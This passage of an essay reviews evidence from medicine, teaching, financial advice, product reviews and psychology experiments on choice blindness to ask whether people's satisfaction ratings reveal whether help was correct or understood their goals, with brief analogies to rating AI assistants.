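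Illness could also affect ratings more directly, but the direction is unclear. Hays suggested that sicker patients may get more of a clinician's time. Anhang Price and colleagues, including Hays, wrote that sicker patients may be harder to satisfy. Each may be true of different patients, and a short questionnaire can't distinguish the two effects.

The survey contains some evidence that the type of question matters. *Primary Care Attributes and Mortality* (Jerant, Fenton and Franks, 2012) used yes-or-no questions about whether a person's usual clinic offered treatment for new problems, preventive care, referrals, and evening and weekend hours, and whether it generally listened to the patient and sought their view when choosing between treatments. Among 52,241 adults, those who answered yes to every question had a death rate 21% lower, after adjustment, than those who answered yes to none.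 By contrast, patients in the same survey, over the same years, who gave the most favourable assessments were more likely to die.

The cheerfulness explanation fits this contrast. People who reported more features tended to be in worse health, while more satisfied people tended to say their health was better. A person's outlook affects how they rate a clinic out of ten more than whether they say it opens on Saturdays. However, people without a usual clinic scored zero on the yes-or-no questions. Leaving them out gave a similar estimate, 19% lower, but it was too imprecise to rule out chance. People who look after their health may also seek out better clinics and live longer for other reasons.

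### Hospitals with more satisfied patients

Most of the evidence outside this one survey is more favourable to patients' judgment. Doyle and colleagues (2013) systematically reviewed 55 studies of patient experience, safety and clinical effectiveness. According to the summary by Trinh, Fortier and Kain (2019) in *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings*, the review found far more positive associations than null ones, and very few negative ones. Boulding and colleagues (2011) linked higher satisfaction with fewer readmissions to hospital. Trinh and colleagues also cite research that found fewer deaths after surgery in hospitals with higher satisfaction scores, and research that found Medicare spent $2,698 less on the average major operation and the following 30 days in hospitals that patients rated highly. Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues (2014) reached a similarly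 positive conclusion in their literature review, *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality*.

The results are more mixed than such summaries suggest. *Elements of patient satisfaction* (Goodrich and Lazenby, 2022) describes a US study in which hospitals with lower mortality had more satisfied patients, but satisfaction was unrelated to complications, readmissions or safety indicators. *Association of patient experience and the quality of hospital care* covered 17 Saudi hospitals from 2019 to 2022 and found modest correlations, around −0.3 to −0.4, between better patient experience and fewer readmissions, shorter stays and fewer infections. After adjusting for the year and for differences between hospitals, the researchers highlighted the links with shorter stays and fewer urinary infections from catheters. Seventeen hospitals are too few to say much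 about the other links.

These findings and Fenton and colleagues' figures can both be correct, because many of the findings compare hospitals, while Fenton's team compared individuals. Suppose that hospital A is well run and hospital B is not, and that each treats 500 frail and 500 robust patients. In A, 4% of frail patients and 1% of robust patients die. In B, 8% and 2% die. Nurses in both hospitals spend more time with frail patients, which makes those patients easier to satisfy. In A, 80% of frail patients and 60% of robust patients are satisfied, compared with 50% and 30% in B.

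Hospital A then has 70% of its patients satisfied and a death rate of 2.5%. Hospital B has 40% satisfied and a death rate of 5%. Someone choosing by average rating would pick the safer hospital. Yet within A, 2.7% of satisfied patients die, compared with 2.0% of dissatisfied ones. Within B, the figures are 5.8% and 4.5%. A researcher who compared patients inside either hospital would find that satisfied patients die more often, although satisfaction had no effect on anyone's treatment.

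Averaging also cancels out some of what makes a single rating hard to interpret. One patient may be cheerful and another may have a grudge, but a hospital with thousands of patients has plenty of both. The average then mostly reflects what the patients have in common, including the hospital's staffing. Some of the studies that Goodrich and Lazenby reviewed found more satisfied patients in hospitals with better nurse staffing and working conditions. If good staffing also prevents deaths, ratings will track survival because patients respond to the part of good management they can see, even though they can't see which deaths the nurses prevented.

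That connection could weaken once hospitals are paid for their scores. Scores rose in every category after the US government began publishing hospital results in 2008, but Trinh and colleagues note that it is unclear whether patients became more satisfied or hospitals got better at managing what the questionnaire covers. For example, a hospital can train staff to explain discharge instructions more warmly without hiring another nurse.

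Studies of individual patients can also link satisfaction to better outcomes, particularly when everyone has the same disease. *Racial and ethnic disparities in self-reported general and mental health status* describes a study of people with lung cancer in which better experiences with specialists were associated with lower mortality among White, Hispanic and Asian patients. Comparing people with the same diagnosis removes some of the differences in illness that confound the national survey, but not all of them, since a patient whose cancer is responding to treatment has good reason to think well of the specialist.

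The favourable studies compare hospitals, so they are more relevant to a company that compares two AI assistants by the average rating of thousands of users. They are of little help to a person who has only her own satisfaction to judge whether an assistant understood her, because she is in the position of a single patient.

### Do doctors gain by saying yes?

Unnecessary care can explain the deaths only if patients want care they don't need, doctors agree to provide it, and agreeing raises satisfaction. There is some evidence for each step. Jerant and colleagues describe patients' requests as ubiquitous in primary care. Fenton and colleagues cite a 2005 randomised trial on requests for advertised antidepressants as evidence that requests strongly influence what doctors prescribe. They also cite a finding that doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to provide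 services of doubtful value, such as early scans for back pain. In a 2018 study, several of the same researchers found that patients were less satisfied when a clinician denied a request.

A patient whose request is refused may still be satisfied, depending on how the doctor says no. Antibiotics for coughs and colds are the usual test case, because patients often expect them and many of these infections are viral. Fenton and colleagues cite a 1997 study of antibiotics for chest infections as evidence that doctors give in to requests and that patients like it. Anhang Price and colleagues cite research on parents who expected antibiotics for a child, and conclude that what a doctor said, and how, affected ratings more than whether the patient received the desired treatment. Some doctors explained why the drug wouldn't help and offered to reconsider if the illness got worse. Refusing this way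 seems to lower satisfaction only slightly, but it takes time, and a doctor with a full waiting room may find it quicker to write a prescription.

The largest test of whether unnecessary care pleases patients found almost no effect. In *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings*, Sanghavi, McWilliams and colleagues (2021) studied the patients of 100,743 primary care clinicians. They used Medicare claims to measure how often each clinician's patients received eight services that rarely help the people who get them, such as scans for uncomplicated headaches and prostate cancer tests for men of 75 or over. They then looked at how patients of the same clinicians rated their care in a separate survey. Few patients were in both samples, so an association could not arise simply because patients who like doctors also demand more tests.

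Sanghavi and colleagues ranked the clinicians by how much low-value care their patients received and divided them into ten equal groups. Average ratings of overall care were 9.16 out of 10 in the group with the least low-value care and 9.13 in the group with the most. On every measure except waiting time, no two groups differed by more than 0.06 points. Ratings of waiting time were about 0.45 points worse where patients received more low-value care. Sanghavi and colleagues suggest that disorganised or overloaded practices may order tests instead of giving patients the time and thought they need.

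This is strong evidence against the idea that doctors can raise their average ratings by providing wasteful care. It is weaker evidence about individual refusals, because the study didn't record what each patient had asked for. A patient who is refused a scan may be annoyed even if doctors who order fewer scans are just as popular overall. Those doctors may be better at explaining, or patients who want many tests may have gone elsewhere. Sanghavi and colleagues note that their results conflict with the 2018 study of denied requests, and attribute the difference partly to that study's use of the same patients for both measurements. Patients who make difficult requests may also be harder to please.

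Pain relief is a harder case because the patient's wish is reasonable and the danger comes later. A study of 182 patients, listed by Trinh and colleagues, found that attempts to control pain were among the main influences on scores in the US hospital survey. Trinh and colleagues argue that doctors who try to satisfy patients after surgery may overprescribe opioids, and that this has contributed to addiction and overdose deaths. This is plausible because relief comes within the hour, while dependence becomes apparent weeks after the patient has returned the questionnaire. But a patient may also give high marks because staff took her pain seriously, whatever they prescribed. Neither a link between pain control and satisfaction nor a rise in prescriptions can show how much of the opioid problem came from pursuing good ratings.

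### What patients can judge

In Sanghavi and colleagues' study, patients of the clinicians with the most wasteful care gave only slightly lower ratings than other patients did. That should reassure doctors who fear the consequences of saying no, but it also means that a high rating was weak evidence that a clinician avoided wasteful care. A high rating was almost equally likely whether or not a clinician's patients received a lot of unnecessary care, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1. One explanation Sanghavi and colleagues offer is that patients can't assess the value of the care they get.

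Studies of technical quality, meaning whether clinicians gave the care that patients' conditions called for, have had similar results. Chang and colleagues (2006) found no association between vulnerable older people's overall ratings of their health care and its technical quality. Fenton and colleagues cite this result and evidence that satisfaction has little or no correlation with standard clinical measures of health plans. For most patients, technical quality is a credence attribute, which they can't readily judge even after receiving care. To measure it, researchers usually need medical records or trained actors who pose as patients.

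The survey's developers accept much of this. Anhang Price and colleagues say that CAHPS surveys leave out technical quality because other sources measure it better. They cover matters for which the patient is the best or only source, such as whether an explanation was understandable. On this view, the low correlation with technical quality isn't a defect, because the surveys and the clinical measures cover different things. This is a good defence of the questionnaires, but it also means that a hospital or patient who treats a high score as proof of good medicine is assuming something the developers never claimed.

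A doctor who listens carefully and asks for the patient's view is more likely to find out what the patient wants, so high ratings for listening should be better evidence that the doctor understood the patient's goals than that the diagnosis was correct. But patients can observe only that the doctor appeared to listen, and none of these studies compared what the doctor thought the patient wanted with what the patient actually wanted. A doctor who listens patiently but misreads the goal may get full marks for listening, explaining, respect and time if the error stays hidden, as it did in Lisbon.

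## Do customers, students and clients reward pleasing over correct service?

Patients' ratings are hard to interpret partly because sick and healthy people may judge the same doctor differently. Students' ratings of teachers can have a similar problem, but several universities have removed most of it by assigning students to teachers at random. If researchers also have a separate measure of teaching quality, such as scores on a later exam, they can check whether the best teachers got the best ratings.

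Ratings can mislead about quality in three ways. They may be unrelated to quality, because raters can't see it or base their ratings on other things. They may fall as quality rises, because good work is less pleasant to receive. Or customers may know what correct service is and prefer something else, like a driver who wants his polluting car to pass an emissions test. A garage that passes the car has understood the driver's goal, so satisfaction can hide a misunderstood goal only in the first two cases.

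### Calculus at the US Air Force Academy

In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) used the records of 10,534 students who attended the US Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007. The Academy randomly assigns students to classes of about 20 in its compulsory courses, so able students can't seek out the best professors. Everyone who teaches introductory calculus follows the same syllabus and gives the same exam. The professors also share the marking, each taking one question for the whole course, so none of them can improve their ratings by marking generously.

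Students then have to take courses that build on calculus, including physics, aeronautics and electrical engineering. Carrell and West could therefore estimate how much each calculus professor improved students' results in calculus and, separately, in the later courses.

Students of higher-rated professors did better in calculus but worse afterwards. The professor who ranked last for later results had the sixth-best ratings. On a question about how effectively the instructor had helped the student learn, a professor with a one-point higher average rating stood 0.54 standard deviations higher among professors for calculus results and 0.45 lower for later results. All six questions that Carrell and West report showed this pattern, including the one about how much students had learned, but three of the six negative associations with later results were significant only at the 10% level.

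These differences are too small for a student to notice. A professor one standard deviation above the average raised results in later courses by 0.05 standard deviations, so having a professor rated one point higher lowered later results by about 0.02 standard deviations (0.45 × 0.05). The popular professors therefore did little harm, and the study matters because of what it implies about using ratings to find good teachers.

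The evidence that ratings fall as quality rises is also shakier than it looks. Carrell and West ranked the professors by their estimated effect on calculus results and again by their effect on later results, and found a correlation of −0.68 between the two rankings. But their estimates of how much professors vary imply a much weaker correlation:

−0.0004 / √(0.0028 × 0.0025) ≈ −0.15

The covariance of the two effects was not significantly different from zero. Carrell and West made a weaker claim in an earlier version of the paper, that student evaluations were poor predictors of later results across all the subjects it covered. The safest conclusion is that ratings did not identify the professors who prepared students best for later courses.

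Carrell and West could only speculate about the cause. Professors see the exam in advance, and less experienced ones may teach mostly what it covers, while more experienced ones teach more broadly. Students can judge how they are doing in calculus this term but not how they will do in aeronautics next year. Alternatively, students with disappointing calculus grades may have worked harder later to make up for them, in which case the unpopular professors may not have taught any better.

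The records don't include the students' goals, so it is also unclear whether the popular professors misread them. A professor who assumes that a class wants to pass the exam, when most of the students want to become engineers, has misread them and may still get excellent ratings. But the Academy requires even humanities students to take engineering courses, and some of them may have wanted only to pass calculus.

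### Why better teaching can be less popular

In a second study with random assignment, *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2014) also measured teachers by how well their students did in later courses. They found that the more effective teachers at Bocconi University in Milan got worse evaluations. In the 2011 version, they put the average gap in later results between students of the best and worst teachers at about 43% of a standard deviation. That is much larger than Carrell and West's 0.05, but theirs is the effect of a typical difference between professors, not the gap between the two extremes.

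To explain the result, Braga and colleagues suggest that students rate a course by how good an experience it was. A demanding teacher makes the term less enjoyable, and students fill in the form before they see the benefit. The study also found that evaluations vary with the weather on the day, which is good evidence that mood affects ratings, since the weather has nothing to do with how much a teacher has taught. But the weather affects all teachers equally, so it doesn't explain why better teachers get lower ratings. That explanation depends on good teaching being harder work for students.

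*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) tested this more directly in an experiment at Harvard. It randomly assigned 149 students from two introductory physics courses to groups for two consecutive classes, one on statics and one on fluids. Each group had one class as a polished lecture, in which the instructor solved the example problems while students filled in the answers. In its other class, students first tried the problems in small groups with the instructor's help, then saw the same solutions. The handouts were identical. After each class, students said how much they felt they had learned, then took a 12-question test. A researcher who had not seen the teaching materials wrote the tests from a list of learning objectives.

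Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active classes than after the lectures, but rated how much they felt they had learned 0.56 standard deviations lower. They also rated the lectures as better teaching, and more of them wanted all their physics classes taught as lectures.

The size of the second difference gives a rough idea of how misleading one student's approval can be. Suppose that feelings of learning follow a bell curve, and that half the students at a lecture feel they have learned enough to approve of it. A drop of 0.56 standard deviations would leave only about 29% approving of the active class. Approval would then be about 1.7 times as likely after the lecture (a likelihood ratio of 0.50 / 0.29). If a student was equally likely to have attended either class, and we knew only that she approved, there would be a 63% chance that she had been to the lecture, where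 students learned less.

Deslauriers and colleagues interviewed 17 of the students afterwards. Fifteen found the active classes disjointed, 14 described frustration or confusion, and all but one found the lecture more enjoyable and easier to follow. Students seem to have assumed that because they could easily follow a solution, they had learned to solve the problem. In the survey, students who thought the instructor was effective felt they had learned more, and once the analysis allowed for this, the type of class made no further difference to how much they felt they had learned. Students who knew more physics at the start judged their learning more accurately, as one would expect if people need some knowledge of a subject to recognise what they don't know about it.

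The experiment covered only two classes, late in a semester, and students might have come to like the method with more practice. In a later course that used active teaching throughout, the instructor spent 20 minutes near the beginning explaining why it can feel ineffective. At the end of the course, over 65% of students said their view of it had improved significantly. The course had no comparison group that missed the talk, so some students may have changed their minds just from spending a semester learning this way.

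### Students whose ratings did follow their learning

Not all students mistake effort for failure. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* describes a randomised trial with a similar design, in which medical students felt they had learned more in the active sessions, enjoyed them more and rated the instructor as more effective. The paper suggests that these students may have judged their own learning better because they all had a degree and a year of medical school behind them. But their feelings didn't depend on how well they had done academically, which slightly weakens that explanation. The different material may also have mattered.

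Students in ordinary courses can have only a mild dislike of active teaching. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. The difference is in the same direction as the Harvard result, but most students in both kinds of class were content. A student's report that she had learned a great deal would therefore be only weak evidence that her class had little group activity, with a likelihood ratio of 1.14 (0.77 / 0.675).

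Ratings sometimes don't rise when students learn more. Allen and Baughman (2016), in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, randomly assigned tutorial groups to one of two statistics workshops. In one, students took part in an experiment and analysed their own data. In the other, they heard about the experiment and analysed data prepared beforehand. Students who took part had higher knowledge and confidence, but they didn't give better evaluations or report more satisfaction. Only 39 students filled in the questionnaire, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference in satisfaction.

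Studies of teaching evaluations disagree about whether students learn more from instructors they rate highly. Peter Cohen's 1981 review of courses taught in several parallel sections found an average correlation of 0.43 between instructors' ratings and their students' achievement. A 2017 meta-analysis by Uttl, White and Gonzalez concluded that ratings and learning are unrelated, and attributed much of the earlier correlation to small studies with unusually strong results.

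Part of the disagreement may come from when researchers measure learning. Studies of parallel sections usually compare ratings with an exam in the same course. On that measure, Carrell and West also found a positive relationship, with a correlation of 0.36 between professors' ranks for ratings and for calculus results. The correlation was −0.31 when the ranks were based on results in later courses. Student ratings may therefore help a university identify who gets students through this year's exam, but they may be uninformative or misleading about who prepares students for the next course.

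Ratings can also help a university predict what students will do next. Carrell and West cite a 2009 study by Florian Hoffmann and Philip Oreopoulos, which found that instructors' perceived quality affected whether students dropped a course and whether they took more courses in the subject. A lecturer who makes physics enjoyable may keep students in the subject who would otherwise have left. Students at the Academy could not leave the compulsory courses, so Carrell and West's measure of later results does not include this benefit of popular professors.

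### Financial advisers who agree with their clients

Exams can measure what students learned, but someone who asks how to invest for retirement may not find out for decades whether the advice was good, and even then can't easily separate the effect of the advice from that of the market. To measure the quality of financial advice, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained auditors to advisers, posing as ordinary clients, in *The Market for Financial Advice*.

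The auditors made more than 250 visits in and around Boston. In a 2015 statement on the study, Schoar said that about half of the visits began with a client who held a mistaken belief. Some wanted to chase past returns by buying whatever had recently gone up. Others kept their savings in their employer's shares, so they could lose their job and savings together. Other auditors arrived with the portfolio a textbook would recommend, a broad spread of low-fee index funds. Index funds track a market, while the managers of active funds charge more to try to beat it.

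Advisers generally failed to correct the mistakes, and they encouraged clients who were chasing returns. They strongly pushed actively managed funds in 50% of the sessions and encouraged index funds in only 7.5%. When they mentioned fees, they usually played them down.

Mullainathan and colleagues found that advisers recommended expensive funds even to clients with textbook portfolios. An adviser whose main aim was to please would have congratulated these clients and left their money where it was. Fees explain why advisers agreed with clients who chased returns but not with those who held index funds, because the first group is easy to sell an active fund to and the second has to be talked out of what it holds. Advisers seem to have agreed with clients when it helped them make a sale.

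Schoar also reported that advisers with a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in the client's interest, gave better and less biased advice than those who were only registered as brokers. Incentives could explain this, but the auditors did not decide who had the duty, and more conscientious people may choose to become fiduciaries. The study provides little evidence about misunderstanding, because an adviser who sells an unnecessary fund probably knows that the client wants a comfortable retirement. It also measured the advice and not how real clients felt about it, so it can't show that the worst advisers had the happiest clients.

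*First Impressions Matter* (Agnew, Bateman and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment on how clients form their opinion of an adviser. Participants heard conflicting advice from different advisers on a series of financial topics, some much easier to judge than others. Advisers who began with good advice on an easy topic earned trust, and participants kept following them when they later gave bad advice on a hard one.

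Some of that trust is reasonable. An adviser who gets an easy question wrong is unlikely to do better on a difficult one, so a correct answer rules out the least competent. But it doesn't distinguish an honest adviser from one who plans to sell an overpriced fund next, since both will recommend paying off an expensive credit card. Correct answers to easy questions can also mislead when no one is dishonest, as when an assistant earns a traveller's trust by getting the dates and price right without knowing why she is going.

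### Star ratings and repairs

Ratings by buyers of ordinary products are a weak guide to how well those products perform in a laboratory, even though these buyers, unlike investors, use what they bought. *Navigating by the Stars* (Bart de Langhe, Philip Fernbach and Donald Lichtenstein, 2016) compared average online ratings of 1,272 products in 120 categories with scores from *Consumer Reports*, an American magazine that tests products. The average correlation was about 0.18. Given two products of the same kind, the one with the higher rating also had the higher test score only 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

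When one of two products has the better rating, the odds that it is the better product are about 1.3:1, compared with 1:1 without the ratings. Many of the averages were also based on too few ratings to be reliable, which is a different problem from buyers being unable to judge. The ratings were biased as well, because buyers rated more expensive products and premium brands higher than other products with the same test score.

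A laboratory score may be a poor standard for judging buyers' ratings, because buyers and testers may value different things. A buyer may care about how a pushchair looks or how easily it folds with one hand, while the magazine gives these little weight. The ratings could then correlate poorly with the laboratory score and still be an excellent guide to what buyers want. This objection is weaker for products such as car seats, where parents care most about protection in a crash and hardly any of them will ever see it tested.

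Repairs are harder to rate than products because they are credence goods. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter tested remedies in a laboratory experiment with 936 participants, who played buyers and sellers of such goods. Making sellers liable for providing a treatment that solved the problem improved the market's efficiency considerably. Letting buyers verify which treatment they had received had little effect. Letting sellers build a reputation, by allowing buyers to recognise them and remember earlier dealings, also had little effect. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability it did not make the market more efficient.

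The failure of reputation is the most relevant of these results, because ratings are a way of building reputation. A buyer can avoid a seller whose cheap treatment failed, but he is as satisfied with a seller who sells him more treatment than he needs as with an honest one. Being able to recognise sellers also did not consistently help consumers in Erlei and Meub's simulations.

### Drivers who want their cars to pass

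Many American states require cars to pass an emissions test and let private garages carry it out. The car owners who pay for these tests usually want a pass rather than an accurate result. Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed, which gave them a reason to be lenient.

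Competition and pass rates could be correlated for reasons other than lenient testing, such as newer cars in districts with many garages. These reasons are less convincing as the whole explanation because garages lose customers after failing their cars, which shows how drivers' choices could put pressure on a garage. Clinicians face the same pressure when patients ask for an unnecessary prescription, except that the patient may sincerely believe the drug will help.

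A garage that passes a driver's car understands both his goal and the state's, but meets his and works against the state's. Nobody has misread a goal, whether we take the driver or the state as the principal. The driver's satisfaction shows only that a regulator shouldn't judge garages by their customers' reviews, and we shouldn't count it as evidence that people can't recognise a misunderstanding.

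Teaching evaluations can contain some of this too. A student may choose an undemanding course for the easy grade and then praise the lecturer. The Air Force Academy's shared marking rules out the simplest version of this explanation. But a professor who coached students for the exam could still have given them something they knowingly wanted. Part of what looks like hidden harm in Carrell and West's results may therefore have been a trade-off that some students were happy to make.

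### When ratings improve what sellers do

Although ratings have so far looked like a poor way to choose between sellers, they may still be useful if sellers behave better because they know customers will rate them. eBay provided a test of this in 2008, when it stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings, which sellers could previously use to retaliate against buyers who complained. Tobias Klein, Christian Lambertz and Konrad Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, found that buyers became more satisfied after the change, although sellers left the site no faster than before. They concluded that satisfaction rose because the sellers who stayed had started to treat their customers better, not because bad sellers had left.

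This is encouraging, and it is hard to explain as noise in the ratings. Buyers' ratings rose after the change, even though buyers had less reason to hold back criticism and we would expect their ratings of the same service to fall. But the evidence of better conduct also comes from buyers' ratings. These cover whether the description was accurate and the parcel arrived promptly, which buyers can judge well, and would miss a decline in anything buyers can't judge.

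*Consumer Reviews and Regulation* (Chiara Farronato and Georgios Zervas, 2022) compares diners' reviews of New York restaurants on Yelp with the findings of health inspectors, who visit restaurants regardless of what customers think of them. The reviews were more informative about problems that diners experience themselves, such as pests and food at the wrong temperature, than about other violations. Restaurants that were more exposed to Yelp also tended to be cleaner in the respects that reviews revealed. Farronato and Zervas call this result suggestive, because restaurants that attract many reviews may differ in other ways.

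Diners' reviews may make restaurants cleaner, but an owner who cares only about reviews has no reason to fix a fault that diners never notice. Similarly, ratings probably push an agent to correct the misunderstandings its principals notice, but not the ones they miss.

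## Do people notice when help has harmed them or missed what they wanted?

Randomised trials are a good way to find effects of help that recipients fail to notice, because they compare recipients with similar people who didn't get the help. Researchers have also tested directly whether people notice getting something they did not want, by asking them to choose and then secretly handing them something else.

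### Boys who were grateful for their counsellors

In the 1930s Richard Cabot, a Harvard physician, designed the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, a programme to keep boys in two cities next to Boston from becoming delinquents. As Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019) describe in *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*, psychologists sorted 650 boys into pairs similar in health, temperament, home life and much else, and a coin toss decided which boy in each pair would have a counsellor. Wartime shortages reduced the study to 253 pairs in 1942. Counsellors visited their boys about twice a month for an average of five and a half years. They tutored the boys, took them on trips, encouraged them to go to summer camp and church, and advised their families. The other boys received no special services.

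Follow-ups in 1948 and 1956 found no effect on crime. For *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects* (1978), the criminologist Joan McCord traced 480 of the 506 men about thirty years after the programme ended, when they were in their forties. She searched official records and sent the men questionnaires. The programme seemed to have done harm when she compared the treated men with the other group, even though the treated men's own opinions suggested that it had helped them.

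About two thirds of the treated men who answered McCord's questionnaire said the programme had helped, according to NZ Skeptics' *Is Counselling Useful?* (1995). Only 113 of the 253 treated men answered, so this is about 75 men, and grateful men may have been more likely to reply. The questionnaire also asked how the programme had helped, which prompts people to think of benefits. But the gratitude seems to have been sincere. On Freakonomics Radio's *When Helping Hurts*, McCord's former research assistant recalled men volunteering that they would have gone to prison without their counsellors.

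The records showed that treated men were more likely to have symptoms of alcoholism or mental illness, to have high blood pressure or heart trouble, to work in less prestigious jobs and to die before the age of 35. Among men with a criminal record, 78% of the treated group had committed at least two crimes, compared with 67% of the control group. Northeastern University's *Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study* reports that the treated men did not do better on any outcome. One explanation McCord tested was that boys picked up bad habits from each other when the programme brought them together. A man who had picked up bad habits at summer camp could still remember it fondly.

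Later researchers have questioned the evidence of harm. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2022), in *Cohort Profile*, point out that McCord's 1978 analysis did not keep the pairs together, and that she never addressed whether the 26 men she could not find differed from the rest. They also cite a calculation that the treated boys had started out slightly worse off on 19 of 20 characteristics. McCord dealt with the first problem in 1981 by comparing 241 complete pairs, and the treated men still did worse. Of these men, 42% had a conviction for a serious crime, an early death, or a diagnosis of alcoholism or severe mental illness, compared with 32% of the other group.

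By the end of 2017, 91% of the treated men and 85% of the others had died. Welsh and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in how long the two groups lived, and concluded that the effect on mortality in middle age had not persisted. The death rate was 18% higher in the treated group, but the confidence interval ran from 2% lower to 41% higher, so the estimate cannot rule out some harm. They did not test whether the effect on crime had lasted.

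Even if the programme did harm on average, some of the grateful men may have been right. A gap of ten percentage points would appear if the programme ruined ten lives in a hundred and changed no others, or if it ruined thirty and rescued twenty. But if it had saved all 75 or so of the men who said it helped from one of the bad outcomes on McCord's 1981 list, it must have pushed about 100 others into one, to leave 25 more men in the treated group with such an outcome overall. More likely, many of the 75 were grateful for something else, such as help with reading, or were wrong about what the programme had done for them. None of them could check, because they couldn't see how their own lives would have gone without a counsellor and could only compare themselves with strangers in the other group.

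### Patients who would have recovered anyway

Single-session psychological debriefing takes people through a traumatic event soon after it happens, to try to prevent lasting distress. Many people who have had a session say they found it useful. Jonathan Bisson and colleagues (1997), in *Randomised Controlled Trial of Psychological Debriefing for Victims of Acute Burn Trauma*, randomly assigned 133 burns patients to a session or no session. Thirteen months later, 26% of the debriefed patients had post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 9% of the others. The debriefed patients had worse burns and more distress at the start, so the session may not have caused the whole difference.

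In a second trial, reported in *Psychological Debriefing for Road Traffic Accident Victims*, Richard Mayou, Anke Ehlers and Michael Hobbs (2000) found that patients who had been debriefed had more psychiatric symptoms, pain and anxiety about travelling as passengers three years after their accidents than those who had not. The session seems to have done most harm to the people it was meant for. Patients who were very distressed at first generally stayed distressed if they were debriefed, while those who were not debriefed generally recovered.

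People might understandably thank a debriefer who had made their recovery less likely. In the burns trial, 74% of the debriefed patients did not have the disorder at thirteen months. These patients had talked through a terrible experience with a sympathetic professional and had not developed lasting symptoms of the disorder. They had no way of knowing that the figure was 91% among patients who missed the session.

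In *A Controlled Trial of Arthroscopic Surgery for Osteoarthritis of the Knee* (2002), Bruce Moseley and colleagues randomly assigned 180 people with arthritic knees to one of three procedures. The surgeon either rinsed out the joint, rinsed and trimmed it, or performed a sham operation, making small cuts in the skin and acting out the surgery without putting any instruments into the knee. Patients did not know which procedure they had received. In earlier studies without a comparison group, about half the patients had reported relief from pain. In this one, neither group that had real surgery reported less pain or better function than the sham group at any point in two years.

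The trial took place at one hospital for military veterans with one surgeon, so it can't settle the value of every such operation. It does show that a patient's satisfaction is poor evidence about whether the operation worked, even though it is good evidence about his pain. He knows better than anyone whether his knee hurts less, but he can't tell whether it would have improved without the surgery.

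The helpers in these trials generally knew what the recipients wanted. For example, knee patients wanted less pain, and the surgeon was trying to reduce it. The trials are therefore evidence of a welfare gap. People may be better at noticing a misread goal than a welfare gap, if they compare the result with their own wishes.

### Handing people something they did not choose

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) tested whether people compare what they get with what they chose in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*. An experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces and asked the participant to point to the more attractive one. He then laid the photographs face down, slid one across the table and asked the participant to pick it up and explain the choice. In 3 of the 15 rounds, he used a card trick to hand over the face the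 participant had just rejected.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that participants noticed only 13% of the photo swaps at the time. In most of the other cases they showed what psychologists call choice blindness, explaining why they preferred a face they had turned down seconds earlier. Some mentioned details, such as earrings, that appeared only in the photograph they had rejected.

In *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), the same researchers took the method to a supermarket. Shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, said which they preferred, then were asked to sample their favourite again and explain what they liked about it. The jars had a lid at each end and a hidden partition, so the experimenter could turn one over and serve the other product. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter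 grapefruit.

People can fail to notice when their own stated moral opinions have been reversed. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked 160 people how far they agreed with a series of moral statements. As participants turned the page of the survey, glue on the back of the clipboard pulled off a slip of paper and exposed reversed versions of two statements. Someone who had agreed that an action was acceptable now appeared to have agreed that it was wrong. The experimenter then asked participants to read out some of their answers and explain them. Participants noticed between a third and a half of the changes at the time, and 69% accepted at least one. Many argued for the opposite of what they had originally marked.

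A person's fluent explanation of why they are satisfied is therefore weak evidence that they got what they asked for. Wu cites an older experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. When asked why, they described differences in the stockings, and nobody mentioned the position. If the woman in Lisbon explained her five-star rating, she would probably talk about the terrace. She might be sincere, and we might still learn nothing about why she had wanted to go.

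Choice blindness can also change what people want. Wu cites studies in which participants who had accepted a swapped face were more likely to prefer it later, and in which reversed answers to political questions shifted how people intended to vote. A principal who accepts the wrong result may likewise come to want it. If she were asked a month later whether the agent understood her, her answer would then be misleading, because she would remember her original goal as closer to what the agent delivered than it was.

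### Did they notice and say nothing?

One objection is that the participants had little at stake. They lost nothing by accepting the wrong photograph, whereas a traveller who ends up in the wrong city will complain. People noticed more of the changes to their stated moral opinions than of the swapped faces, which fits the idea that they pay more attention when they care. But the tasks differed in other ways, and participants had nothing at stake in the moral survey either.

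Higher stakes should help people notice a problem most when they can check the result against something they remember. Caring more about the result doesn't give people a comparison they lack. The burns patients had every reason to care about their recovery, but they had no way to know how they would have recovered without the debriefing.

Some participants may also have noticed the swap and kept quiet out of politeness or uncertainty. Wu cites a 2025 pupil-size study suggesting that some people who report nothing have registered the change. This matters more to psychologists studying how well people monitor their own choices than to anyone who relies on approval, because a person who notices a mistake and says nothing gives the same rating as one who missed it.

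A more serious objection is that many participants may not have had a preference. Someone who finds two faces about equally attractive loses nothing if she gets the other one, and an agent that made the swap would not have misread her. The moral survey is harder to explain this way, though people can answer a question they have never thought about. Sun and colleagues interviewed professional travel agents, who found that clients often work out what they want only while planning. When people have no settled goal, their approval can't show whether an agent understood it.

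### The labels used to train AI

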